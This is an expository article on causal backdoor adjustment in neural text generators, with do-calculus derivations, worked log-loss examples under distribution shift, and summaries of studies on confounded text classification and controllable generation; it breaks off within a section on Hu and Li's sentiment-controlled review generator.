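# Backdoor adjustment in neural text generators and its effect under distribution shift

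## Confounders, interventions and the backdoor formula

Backdoor adjustment is a method of causal inference. From data that nobody collected by experiment, it estimates how one variable would behave if someone set another variable to a chosen value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the method its graphical form in the 1990s, for empirical researchers who cannot always run an experiment. Since about 2020, researchers in natural language processing have built it into neural text generators: networks that take an input, such as a table of facts, a news article or a request for a positive review, and produce a text. They hope that an adjusted generator will hold up better under distribution shift, meaning a difference between the population that supplied the training data and the one on which people use the model. (Computer security has "backdoors" too, hidden triggers that an attacker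 plants in a system. The two ideas share only the word.)

Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, illustrate the underlying problem with an imagined medical research centre that trains a classifier to find diagnoses in the written notes of several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how their doctors write, so a site with many cases may also open every note with the same boilerplate. The classifier comes to rely on such formatting, and its accuracy falls at hospitals that supplied no training data. The illness and the boilerplate correlate because the hospital site influences both, even though the illness does not cause the boilerplate.

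A variable like the hospital site is a confounder because it influences both the input and the output. It creates a spurious correlation between them, an association that does not come from any effect of one on the other and may vanish in other data.

### What ordinary training makes a generator learn

Many of the systems that researchers have adjusted are encoder-decoders. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, built one from two networks. The encoder turns an input sequence into a vector of fixed length. The decoder produces the output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on that vector and on the tokens before it. For an input x and an output text y, the pair of networks computes

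p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

Later encoder-decoders, such as T5 and BART, use the transformer architecture, and their decoders access the whole encoded input through cross-attention. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field has since moved to decoder-only models, in which a single module handles both input and output. New encoder-decoders still appear, such as those in *T5Gemma 2* (2025), which start from decoder-only weights. The choice matters little for backdoor adjustment, since both designs compute p(y | x).

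Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the average log-probability of the outputs in the training pairs. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, shows that this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions, from the training data to the model. *Beyond Surface Reasoning* (2025) states that, at the optimum, the model's conditional probabilities equal those of the data. A real network only approximates them, because no setting of its weights reproduces the data's distribution exactly.

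The target of ordinary training is therefore p(y | x) in the training population. It combines the effect of x on y with every association that a confounder added, and p(y | x) alone is not enough to separate them. Aboulalaâ writes of the language model that "no term in its objective refers to the world".

More training data reduces accidental correlations due to small samples, but it does not remove confounding. A million more notes from the same hospitals would only pin down the link between boilerplate and diagnosis more precisely. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) is therefore only partly right that training guards against spurious or accidental relationships as long as there are enough training instances. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, makes the general point that a statistician's prior beliefs about a parameter matter less as the sample grows, whereas the answer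 to a causal question stays sensitive to causal assumptions however large the sample is.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph represents such assumptions with a node for each variable and arrows from cause to effect. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. *Causal Diagrams* (2017) calls X an ancestor of Y, and Y a descendant of X, if one can get from X to Y by following the arrows from tail to head. No variable may be its own ancestor. An arrow means only that one variable may influence another, so leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim because it rules that influence out.

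In a collection of customer reviews, let X be a review's sentiment (positive or negative), Y whether its text mentions food, and Z the category of the thing reviewed (a restaurant or something else). Suppose that people in this collection tend to like restaurants and dislike the rest, and that restaurant reviews naturally tend to mention food. The graph then has arrows Z → X and Z → Y, so the category is a confounder.

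Mediators and colliders need different treatment from confounders. A mediator is a variable through which the input affects the output. If angry customers write longer reviews, and longer reviews have more room to mention food, then length is a mediator (X → length → Y). A collider is a variable that two others both influence. If readers award a "helpful" badge partly for a review's sentiment and partly for its remarks on food, then the badge is a collider (X → badge ← Y).

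These positions determine whether a path carries an association. A path through a confounder or a mediator carries one until we condition on that variable, which means comparing only cases where it has the same value. A collider blocks its path until we condition on it. For example, among reviews that earned the badge, one with an unappealing sentiment probably earned it for its remarks on food, so sentiment and food correlate there even if they are unrelated in the whole collection. Pearl (1995) gives the exact rule in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in the set. A set that blocks every path between two variables "d-separates" them, and they are then independent given the set.

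Controlling for every variable is therefore a mistake. Conditioning on the category removes a spurious correlation, but conditioning on length would remove part of the effect under study, and conditioning on the badge would create a new correlation.

### Observing a value and setting it

Probability theory's standard notation for conditioning covers observations but not actions. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, illustrates this with a barometer. Someone who observes a low reading has reason to expect a storm, but forcing the needle down by hand reveals nothing about the weather. Ordinary conditioning on "the reading is low" treats the two cases alike.

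The notation do(x) marks the second case. In a causal graph every variable is a function of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and of some random disturbance. The operation do(x) deletes the function that used to determine X, puts the constant x in its place and leaves all the other functions as they were. On the graph, it removes every arrow into X. For the reviews, the joint distribution before the intervention is

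p(z, x, y) = p(z) · p(x | z) · p(y | x, z),

and setting x strikes out the middle factor, because the category no longer has a say in the sentiment. What remains is p(z) · p(y | x, z).

A user who asks a generator for a positive review intervenes on the sentiment, X. In the training data, X was the sentiment a customer happened to have, and it carried information about what the customer had bought. The user's request need not carry that information, which is the main reason to think that p(y | do(x)) might be a better target for a generator than p(y | x).

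### The backdoor criterion

Nobody can collect data under do(x) after the fact, so the question is when ordinary data suffice. A backdoor path is a path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y. By Pearl's criterion, a set of variables Z will do for estimating the effect of X on Y if

- no member of Z is a descendant of X, and
- Z blocks every backdoor path between X and Y.

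In that case

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z).

This is the backdoor adjustment formula. The plain conditional can be written in the same form, p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z | x), and differs only in its weights. It weights each category by its share among reviews with sentiment x, whereas the adjustment formula uses the category's share among all reviews.

Choosing Z requires care, because a variable can be a confounder on one path and a collider on another. Suppose the customer's age influences both the category and the sentiment, and the website influences both the category and the mention of food. Holding the category fixed blocks X ← Z → Y but opens X ← age → Z ← website → Y, where the category is a collider. Adding either age or website to the adjustment set blocks that path again. Pearl's 1995 paper contains a graph of nearly this shape, in which adjusting for the obvious confounder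 alone gives the wrong answer.

### The three rules and the derivation

The formula follows from Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain do(·). Let A be the variables already set by intervention, B the variables whose term the rule changes, and W any other observed variables. Each rule holds if A and W together block every path between B and Y in a copy of the graph with certain arrows removed. The rules differ in which arrows they remove.

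- Rule 1 drops an observation: p(y | do(a), b, w) = p(y | do(a), w). The pruning removes the arrows into A.
- Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation: p(y | do(a), do(b), w) = p(y | do(a), b, w). The pruning removes the arrows into A and the arrows out of B.
- Rule 3 drops an action: p(y | do(a), do(b), w) = p(y | do(a), w). The pruning removes the arrows into A, and then the arrows into those members of B that are not ancestors of W.

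With these the adjustment formula takes three lines:

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(y | do(x), z) p(z | do(x))  [total probability]

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(y | do(x), z) p(z)  [Rule 3]

p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z)  [Rule 2]

The first line splits the cases by z using ordinary probability and needs no causal rule. Rule 3 allows p(z) in place of p(z | do(x)). Once the arrows into X are removed, every path from X to Z starts with an arrow out of X. Since Z is not a descendant of X, each of these paths contains a collider, which blocks it. Setting the sentiment of a review therefore does not change what the customer bought. Rule 2 removes the last do(·), because only the backdoor paths remain once the arrows out of X are removed, and Z blocks all of them by assumption. Among reviews of one category, it thus makes no difference whether someone set the sentiment or only observed it.

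Backdoor adjustment uses only Rules 2 and 3 of the calculus, each once and in its simplest form, with no earlier intervention. The full calculus also yields results such as front-door adjustment, which uses a measured mediator to get around an unmeasured confounder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The do-calculus*, Huang and Valtorta and, independently, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2006 that the calculus is complete, meaning that if the rules cannot remove do(·) from an expression, no other method can compute it from observational data and the graph alone.

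### Sentiment and food in numbers

In a numerical example, half of the reviews are of restaurants and half are of other things. In the training data, 90% of positive reviews are of restaurants and 90% of negative ones are not. Food appears in 90% of restaurant reviews and 10% of the others, whatever the sentiment. A thousand such reviews break down as follows.

| Sentiment and category | Reviews | Texts that mention food |
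|---|---|---|
| Positive, restaurant | 450 | 405 |
| Positive, other | 50 | 5 |
| Negative, restaurant | 50 | 45 |
| Negative, other | 450 | 45 |

Of the 500 positive reviews, 410 (82%) mention food, which matches the formula for the plain conditional: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For negative reviews, the figure is 18%. A generator with ordinary training will therefore approximately reproduce these rates, even though sentiment has no effect on whether a review mentions food in this example.

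The adjusted figure replaces the weights 0.9 and 0.1 with the overall shares of the two categories, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. The sum is the same for negative reviews, so the gap of 64 percentage points disappears. For reviews drawn from the same distribution as the training data, 82% is the correct forecast. The adjusted figure can be a better forecast only where the relationship between sentiment and category has changed.

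The formula applies unchanged when y is a generator's full text instead of a yes or no about food. The adjusted distribution can be sampled by drawing a category from p(z), here by tossing a coin, and then generating a positive review of that category. A network that produces one token at a time must either keep the drawn category to the end or update the category weights as the text grows. After the words "our waiter", for example, the review is almost certainly of a restaurant. Weighting the two categories equally at every token does not give the adjusted distribution.

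The 50% depends on the assumed causal graph as well as the data. Suppose that the arrow between sentiment and category ran the other way, because happy people feel moved to write about restaurants and unhappy people about their broken appliances. The category would then be a mediator, X → Z → Y. There would be no backdoor path to adjust for, and the correct value of p(food | do(positive)) would be 82%. Both graphs fit the table perfectly, and no number of further reviews could decide between them. Pearl considers it the basic limitation of the approach that the results rest on the assumptions in the graph, which observational data usually cannot test.

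The formula uses p(y | x, z) for every category, so every input of interest must also be able to occur with every value of the confounder. This is the overlap condition, which Feder and colleagues call positivity. If all the positive reviews were of restaurants, the table would contain no data on positive reviews of other things, and a network would have to extrapolate. In the actual table, the 50 positive reviews of other things have as much total weight in the adjusted estimate as the 450 positive restaurant reviews. The stronger the confounding, the more the adjusted estimate depends on a few unusual examples.

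Feder and colleagues add a condition that is easy to forget with text, that a treatment should not have hidden versions with different effects. The label "positive" may well fail it, because it covers both lukewarm approval and great enthusiasm and so does not determine what setting the sentiment to positive would mean.

### Variational autoencoders and evaluation scores

The calculation also supposed that somebody recorded the category. Where nobody did, a system has to infer the confounder, often from a proxy, a measured variable that carries information about an unmeasured one. A common tool for this is the variational autoencoder, which Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, treats as one of the two cornerstone families of latent-variable generators. A latent variable z is an unobserved code from which a decoder produces the text y. The prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution,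 gives the spread of codes in the absence of any text. Computing p(y) exactly would mean integrating over all possible codes, which is infeasible, so a second network, the inference network q(z | y), estimates which codes could have produced a given text. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log p(y) ≥ E_q[log p(y | z)] − KL(q(z | y) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation rewards codes from which the decoder can reconstruct the text, and the divergence penalises codes that depart from the prior. In a causal system, the decoder also takes the input x, and z represents the confounder. Sampling z from p(z) at generation time, independently of x, then follows the form of the adjustment formula. However, a good fit to the texts does not guarantee that the learned code resembles the real confounder.

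Researchers mostly score the resulting texts by their overlap with human-written reference texts. BLEU, from machine translation, measures precision, the share of the output's word sequences, usually of one to four words, that also occur in the reference, and penalises output that is too short. ROUGE, from summarisation, began as a measure of recall, the share of the reference's word sequences that occur in the output. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), and is used for classifiers as well as texts. Small differences count in this literature. For example, Cho and colleagues reported a rise from 33.30 to 33.87 BLEU as an improvement. None of these scores measures meaning. The output "the soup was not cold" contradicts the reference "the soup was cold", but has a single-word precision of 4/5, a recall of 4/4 and an F1 of 0.89.

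Perplexity is measured on existing text, not generated text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a model assigns to the text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is another form of the training objective, and a model can do well on it without doing well at tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning, their encoder-decoder with 8 billion parameters had a perplexity comparable to that of a decoder-only model half its size, but performed worse than that model when given only a few examples of a task.

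## When adjustment should help on new data, and when it should hurt

Backdoor adjustment estimates what would happen to the output if someone set the input, but users of a generator usually care about how well it predicts the texts that go with their own inputs. These goals coincide only under certain conditions, and the review example is small enough to work the conditions out exactly. There, the plain conditional distribution predicts food in 82% of positive reviews and 18% of negative ones, while the adjusted distribution predicts it in 50% of both.

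A common score for such forecasts is the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Its unit is the nat, and lower is better. A forecast that gives food a probability of 82% has a loss of −ln 0.82 = 0.198 nats if the text mentions food and −ln 0.18 = 1.715 if it does not. On data like the training data, the plain conditional therefore has an expected loss of 0.82 × 0.198 + 0.18 × 1.715 = 0.471. The adjusted forecast has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 either way.

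Now take two new collections in which half of the reviews are still of restaurants, and 90% of restaurant reviews and 10% of other reviews still mention food. In the balanced collection, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are of restaurants. In the reversed collection, 10% of the positive reviews and 90% of the negative ones are of restaurants.

| Forecast | Like the training data | Balanced | Reversed |
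|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conditional (82% or 18%) | 0.471 | 0.957 | 1.442 |
| Adjusted (50%) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| From the true category (90% or 10%) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

When the new data has the same distribution as the training data, adjustment raises the loss by 0.222 nats per review, which is exactly the information that sentiment carries about food in the training data. It lowers the loss by 0.264 nats on the balanced collection and by 0.749 on the reversed one. Adjustment breaks even when the restaurants' share of positive reviews has fallen from 90% to about 72%, so it still hurts under smaller shifts.

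The bottom row is the best everywhere. If the category is observable at test time, the model should take it as a second input, because averaging over it discards useful information. A user who wants a positive restaurant review does not want a generator that chooses at random between restaurants and other categories. Averaging makes sense only if the category is unavailable or the user does not mind which category the generator writes about.

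### When the two goals coincide

Write q for probabilities in the new population. The best possible forecast there is

q(y | x) = Σ_z q(y | x, z) q(z | x),

whereas the adjustment formula gives Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z), with both factors from the training data. The two are equal if q(y | x, z) = p(y | x, z) and q(z | x) = p(z). In words, the output must respond to input and confounder as before, the confounder must be as common as before, and it must no longer vary with the input. What may change is p(x | z), the confounder's influence on the input.

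This describes a population in which someone assigns x without regard to z, as the operation do(x) does. A review generator would meet these conditions if its users asked for positive and negative reviews without a category in mind, and if half of the reviews useful to them were of restaurants.

Adjustment can beat the plain conditional under a weaker condition than this. A forecast's loss exceeds that of the best forecast by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q(y | x) to that forecast, so adjustment helps whenever the adjusted distribution has a smaller divergence than the plain conditional. In the reversed collection, the best forecast for a positive review would be 18%, with a loss of 0.471. The adjusted forecast of 50% is closer to that than the plain conditional's 82%, so its loss is smaller.

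If the direction of the shift is unknown, 50% is also the cautious choice. Any other forecast has a loss above 0.693 on the balanced collection, so none has a smaller worst-case loss over these three collections. But this argument relies on the symmetry of the example. If x has a real effect on y, or the categories are unequal in size, the adjusted forecast may not be the safest.

### How the conditions fail

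Suppose a new site has 80% restaurant reviews, while people still like 90% of restaurants and 10% of other things. Only p(z) has changed. The plain conditional still has a log loss of 0.471, and the adjusted forecast 0.693. These losses are the same for any mix of categories, because sentiment and food agree (positive with food, or negative without) in 82% of reviews within each category. A shift in the confounder can thus leave its correlation with the input intact, and then adjustment reduces accuracy with no benefit.

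The adjusted forecast is easy to correct if sentiment no longer depends on category and the new category shares are known. At a site where 90% of reviews are for restaurants and sentiment doesn't depend on category, 82% of all reviews mention food. The old adjusted forecast has a loss of 0.693 there. Putting the new shares into the adjustment sum gives a forecast of 82% and a loss of 0.471, without retraining.

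A change in p(y | x, z) is harder to repair. For example, a site might move remarks about food into a separate form, so that restaurant texts mention food only 10% of the time, like all the others. On a balanced collection, the forecast from the true category is now the worst of the three, at 1.204 nats, because it still gives food a high probability in every restaurant review. The plain conditional scores 0.957. The adjusted forecast scores 0.693, but only because its probability of 50% limits the loss when it is wrong. The correct forecast, 10%, would score 0.325.

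Adjusting for the wrong kind of variable can also hurt. If good moods lead people to write about restaurants, the category is a mediator and the 82% is a real effect of sentiment. When only the share of positive reviews changes, the plain conditional remains the best forecast from sentiment alone, and adjustment raises the loss by 0.222 nats in every such population.

Adjusting for a collider causes errors even without a shift. Suppose sentiment and food are unrelated, half of all reviews are positive, and half mention food. Readers give a badge to 90% of the reviews that are positive or mention food and to 10% of the rest, which makes the badge a collider. Among negative reviews, 90% of those with a badge mention food, compared with 10% of those without. Since 70% of all reviews have a badge, the adjustment formula estimates that 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of negative reviews mention food.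 Its estimate for positive reviews is 50%, which is the correct figure for both.

The formula also fails if the output causes the input. The arrow Y → X is then a backdoor path with no variable in between to block it, so no adjustment set exists. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) discusses a good example: models that estimate a person's age in years from molecular data such as DNA methylation. The best known, by Steve Horvath, predicts well in many outside cohorts, though less well for some ethnic groups. Changing a person's methylation would not change their date of birth, so p(age | do(methylation)) is just the distribution of ages in the population, which is useless for prediction. Horvath's model transfers fairly well without estimating any causal effect.

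Many generation tasks avoid this problem. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, counts table-to-text generation, summarisation and translation among the tasks where the direction of causation is clear, because someone writes the output from the input. The direction is less clear when the task is to generate reviews with a requested sentiment. If annotators labelled the sentiment of finished reviews, the text caused the label.

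### Documents that reveal their own topic

The overlap condition can be met by collecting enough reviews when x is only the word "positive", but it is almost impossible to meet when x is a whole document and z is its topic. A report of a football match does not occur with the topic "monetary policy", so the data contain no examples of how a summariser should treat that combination. By Bayes' rule, a document can occur with a topic only if the topic has a non-zero probability given the document. Overlap therefore requires that someone who has read the whole document still be unsure of its topic.

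*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how demanding the overlap condition is. The paper studies a treatment with two values and a long list of covariates, but the same mathematics applies to a topic with two values and a long list of words. If each topic has a probability of at least η given any document, no classifier can identify the topic with an accuracy above 1 − η. So if a topic classifier is right 99% of the time, η is at most 0.01.

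Their second bound limits the total evidence. For two equally common topics, the divergence between documents on one topic and documents on the other cannot exceed (1 − 2η) ln((1 − η)/η), which is 4.5 nats for η = 0.01. This divergence is the sum of what each word contributes given the words before it. If each word contributes 0.05 nats on average, the total reaches the limit after about 90 words. For the bound to hold as documents grow, the average contribution per word must shrink towards zero, which does not happen in human writing.

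D'Amour and colleagues point out that measuring more covariates makes it more plausible that no confounder is missing, but also makes the treatment easier to predict and overlap harder to satisfy. Feder and colleagues draw the same conclusion for text, and warn that a compressed representation can still contain phrases that reveal the treatment.

Where x determines z, a generator that ignores z can fit the training data as well as one that uses it. If the generator ignores z, the sum over z returns p(y | x), so the adjustment changes nothing, even if the system applies the formula exactly. If it uses z, its outputs for combinations of x and z missing from the training data are extrapolations that no training example constrains.

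Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, work around a related problem. They ask, for instance, how the politeness of an email affects the time to a reply. The email's topic and writing level are confounders, which is a reason to adjust for the whole text, but the whole text also determines whether the email is polite. They instead use a small language model to reduce each email to two numbers, the expected outcome for a polite email with this content and for a rude one. This pair drops the features that matter only for recognising politeness. A second model predicts politeness from the pair, which also shows whether overlap holds. The method needs some real variation in politeness among emails with similar confounding content, and it estimates an average effect on a single number. A generator needs a distribution over whole texts, for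 which no equally small summary is available.

### Text classifiers under a controlled shift

Before anyone applied backdoor adjustment to neural generators, Landeiro and Culotta (2016) tried it on text classifiers and deliberately varied the confounding. In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, they used the words in people's tweets to predict whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (2018) extended this work.

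In training, they fit a logistic regression to p(y | x, z), with gender as a feature alongside thousands of words, and estimate p(z) by counting. At test time the gender is unknown, so they predict once for each gender and average the two predictions, weighted by p(z). They say the model should not be read causally, since it would be strange to claim that using a word causes someone to live in a city.

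For the main test, they collected 6,000 users, split evenly among the four combinations of city and gender. They then drew training and test subsets, independently varying the share of men who lived in New York from 10% to 90% in each, while keeping the overall shares of men and New Yorkers fixed. They measured the shift as the difference between the city-gender correlations in the training and test data, and averaged over five random splits for each pair of settings.

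With a large shift (a difference of 0.6 or more in either direction), strong adjustment was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. In one setting it raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. Without any shift, it was at most about 2 points less accurate than the best method. The pattern matches the log-loss table, but adjusting when there is no shift does much less harm here. A second dataset of 50,000 film reviews, with sentiment as the label and horror as the confounder, gave smaller differences because it contains few horror films. Across both datasets and all sizes of shift, adjustment was significantly better than logistic regression in 19 comparisons and worse in 8, with 5 ties.

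The conditions for the backdoor formula do not explain this success. By selecting users according to city and gender, Landeiro and Culotta kept p(x | y, z) fixed, so p(y | x, z) had to change. Bayes' rule shows why the method works all the same:

log [p(NY | x, z) / p(LA | x, z)] = log [p(x | NY, z) / p(x | LA, z)] + log [p(NY | z) / p(LA | z)].

Only the last term shifts, and the gender feature can absorb it. With equal numbers of men and women and of the two cities, this term is some constant c for one gender and −c for the other. If the words predict city equally well for both genders, an assumption built into the regression, the average of the predictions for the two genders exceeds one half exactly when the words alone favour New York. A classifier trained on balanced data would make the same decision. The learned weights are consistent with this account. With adjustment, words such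 as "makeup" and "bestie" had almost no influence on the predicted city, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" kept most of theirs.

The strength of the adjustment mattered. Logistic regression usually penalizes large weights, which keeps the gender feature from capturing the full effect of gender, so gendered words capture the rest. Landeiro and Culotta multiplied the feature's value by 10 so that a small weight would be enough. Under the extreme shifts, this version was about 15 points more accurate than the version with a value of 1, although both use the same formula. A simpler method, discarding data until all four combinations were equally common, did as well as strong adjustment on the tweets. On the film reviews, it did about ten points worse than the other methods because it left too little training data.

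Most naturally occurring shifts were milder. One task was to predict the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, with healthcare as the confounding topic. The correlation between topic and party drifted by up to 0.4 between late 2013 and mid-2016. The F1 of logistic regression fell from 0.785 to 0.64, at which point adjustment was about 8 points better. The exception was the Canadian Parliament, where the governing and opposition parties swapped places between the training and test speeches. Every Liberal in the training speeches belonged to the government, so there was no overlap. With only 5 speakers from the later parliament in the training data, discarding most of the old data worked best, but adjustment worked better once there were 58.

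Two results show the method's limits. With correct gender labels, adjustment raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82, but this gain largely disappeared as the researchers assigned more users the wrong gender in the training data. In Yelp reviews, adjusting for whether a business served food improved sentiment prediction by up to 20% in relative terms, but adjusting for the reviewer's gender made it slightly worse. Men and women wrote such similar reviews that gender was hardly a confounder, and the extra feature only encouraged overfitting.

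In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017), the pair turned to confounders that a model has to predict, sometimes wrongly. Later researchers applied the method in medicine. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) treats the institution that supplied a clinical note as the confounder, much like the hospital site in the example by Feder and colleagues. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) applies the adjustment to representations from larger pretrained models, but still uses logistic regression to classify them.

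### Invariance instead of averaging

Another approach requires that the confounder's traces in the input not affect the prediction, instead of averaging over the confounder. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour et al., 2021) starts from a common stress test, which changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and checks whether the predicted sentiment changes. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if the irrelevant factor Z had been z, all else being equal. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if it gives X(z) and X(z′) the same output for every z and z′.

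Nobody can observe both versions of a real text, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that can be checked with ordinary data. The conditions depend on the causal direction. If the text causes the label, as when readers judge a review's helpfulness, and a confounder links the label to Z, an invariant predictor's outputs are independent of Z. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the review, the outputs are independent of Z among texts with the same label. Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective for violating whichever condition applies, though a predictor can meet that condition without being invariant.

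Their theorems show that this can carry over to a new population if it has the same causal graph and the same p(y), and differs only in the distribution of an unobserved confounder or in how examples entered the sample. When the label causes the text, the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss of all invariant predictors in the new population. When the text causes the label and a confounder is present, the result needs two more assumptions: the parts of the text that Z influences must be independent of the label given Z and the rest of the text, and the confounder and the text must contribute additively to the label. Without additivity, the text could relate to the label differently in each population. Additivity also matters for the backdoor formula. If x and z contribute additively to an expected outcome, a change in p(z) moves all adjusted predictions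 by the same amount, and otherwise it can reorder them.

An invariant predictor is not always the safest choice, because it also ignores features that Z influences but that help predict the label in every population. It has the smallest worst-case loss if such features carry no further information about the label and no value of Z determines the label.

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on Amazon reviews in which they controlled how often the label agreed with the review's sentiment. The two agreed in 30% of the training data and at varying rates in the tests. When agreement reached 80%, the ordinarily trained model predicted helpfulness worse than chance. The matching penalty made accuracy much more stable, but lowered it somewhat on data like the training data. The wrong penalty backfired on one dataset where the label caused the text, making the model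 more sensitive to swapped adjectives. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where negation words correlate with the label "contradiction", the matching penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst group of examples, but the wrong one did not improve it.

All these models output a label. Veitch and colleagues say it is not obvious how to apply their ideas to structured outputs such as answers to questions, and a generator's output is more complex still. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, prove a similar guarantee for image classifiers, but it also requires every value of the factors that determine the label to have occurred in training, so invariance does not help with entirely new content.

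Eisenstein asks which correlations should be removed. Matt Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because context can always reverse a word's meaning. Eisenstein tests this idea on a toy grammar for sentences such as "The pizza was not too greasy", which have a subject, a verb phrase that may contain a negation, and an adjective phrase. Only the verb phrase and adjective phrase determine the sentiment. A parameter α between −1 and 1 controls how strongly pizza is associated with praise and sushi with complaints. At α = 0.8, the four combinations of food and sentiment have the same shares as the four rows of the review table in the previous section.

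When α is not zero, "pizza" is informative about the sentiment, although replacing it with "sushi" would leave the sentiment unchanged. Conversely, if half of all verb phrases contain a negation, whatever the sentiment, then "delicious" occurs equally often in praise and in complaints and is uninformative on its own. Yet changing it to "disappointing" reverses the sentiment of any sentence. Informativeness and invariance are therefore different properties, and only informativeness can be seen in the data without a causal model. Eisenstein concludes that identifying spurious correlations requires knowledge of the domain. He also expects frequencies, such as how often people praise pizza, to change between domains more readily than the meanings of words. If he is right, p(y | x, z) will often be stable enough for adjustment, but p(z) may not be, because it is itself a frequency.

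In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) assume that the distribution of a hidden confounder u changes while p(x, y | u) stays fixed, as in the site with 80% restaurant reviews, where the plain conditional kept its lead. They use this shift to explain why ordinary training so often rivals methods designed for new domains, and why models in a test on sixteen tabular tasks did better with all available variables than with only the causal ones. They prove that under such a shift, a good predictor has to learn what is specific to each environment as well as the invariant relationships.

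Reddy and colleagues give the example of a regression in which y rises with x inside every environment but falls with x in the pooled data. Ordinary regression and three methods built for generalisation all learned the wrong direction. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as the mean and the quantiles, recovered the right direction. Adding a proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further, and adding the confounder itself gave the best ones. They compare this approach to backdoor adjustment, but their model uses the proxy's actual value for each new case instead of averaging over all the values it might have had.

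## Controlling sentiment and gender in text with a planted confounder

The reviews in the worked example use the same proportions as a real experiment. In *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, Hu and Li (2021) trained a generator on Yelp reviews in which 90% of restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of the others were negative. They then had it write reviews with a given sentiment. They planted this correlation by selecting the reviews, so they knew exactly what an adjusted generator should remove. They did the same with gender and occupation in a second dataset of online biographies.

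### The graph and the generator

Let x be the requested attribute (here the sentiment), y the text and z the confounder. The graph has the arrows z → x, z → y and x → y. Hu and Li treat z as unobserved, because the real confounders of a restaurant review would include the restaurant's popularity and the customer's tastes, which nobody records. They add a proxy c, such as the type of food, with an arrow z → c. Labelling a whole corpus is expensive, so they assume that c is available for only a small part of the data. The model factorises as

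p(y, x, z, c) = p(z) · p(x | z) · p(c | z) · p(y | x, z).

The model is a variational autoencoder. The decoder p(y | x, z) and the inference network q(z | y, x, c) both start from the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model. Small networks predict x and c from z. For a review without a label, the inference network receives a dummy value for c, and the objective omits the term that rewards predicting c.

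To generate a positive review, the system samples from the adjustment formula by drawing one code z without regard to sentiment and decoding the whole text from z and the request "positive". It draws z from a small generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The model is fitted to the codes of all the training texts. It replaces the standard normal prior because the codes of real reviews do not follow that prior exactly.

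The same model can also edit an existing sentence. It infers z from the sentence, switches the attribute and decodes again. The result estimates what the sentence would have been with the opposite sentiment, which is a counterfactual rather than an intervention on the population.

### How the sentiment leaks into the confounder

A review usually reveals its sentiment within a few words, whereas the outcome in a medical study is often a single bit, such as whether the patient recovered, and reveals little about which drug the patient took. Because the inference network takes the review as input, the code z can contain the sentiment as well as the category. The decoder can then reconstruct the review from z alone and ignore x. Hu and Li warn that training on the variational objective alone can lead to this result. The sentiment of generated text then depends on the randomly drawn code, and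 the user's request has no effect.

The leak also violates overlap, because a code that contains the sentiment occurs with only one value of x, even though both sentiments occur in each category.

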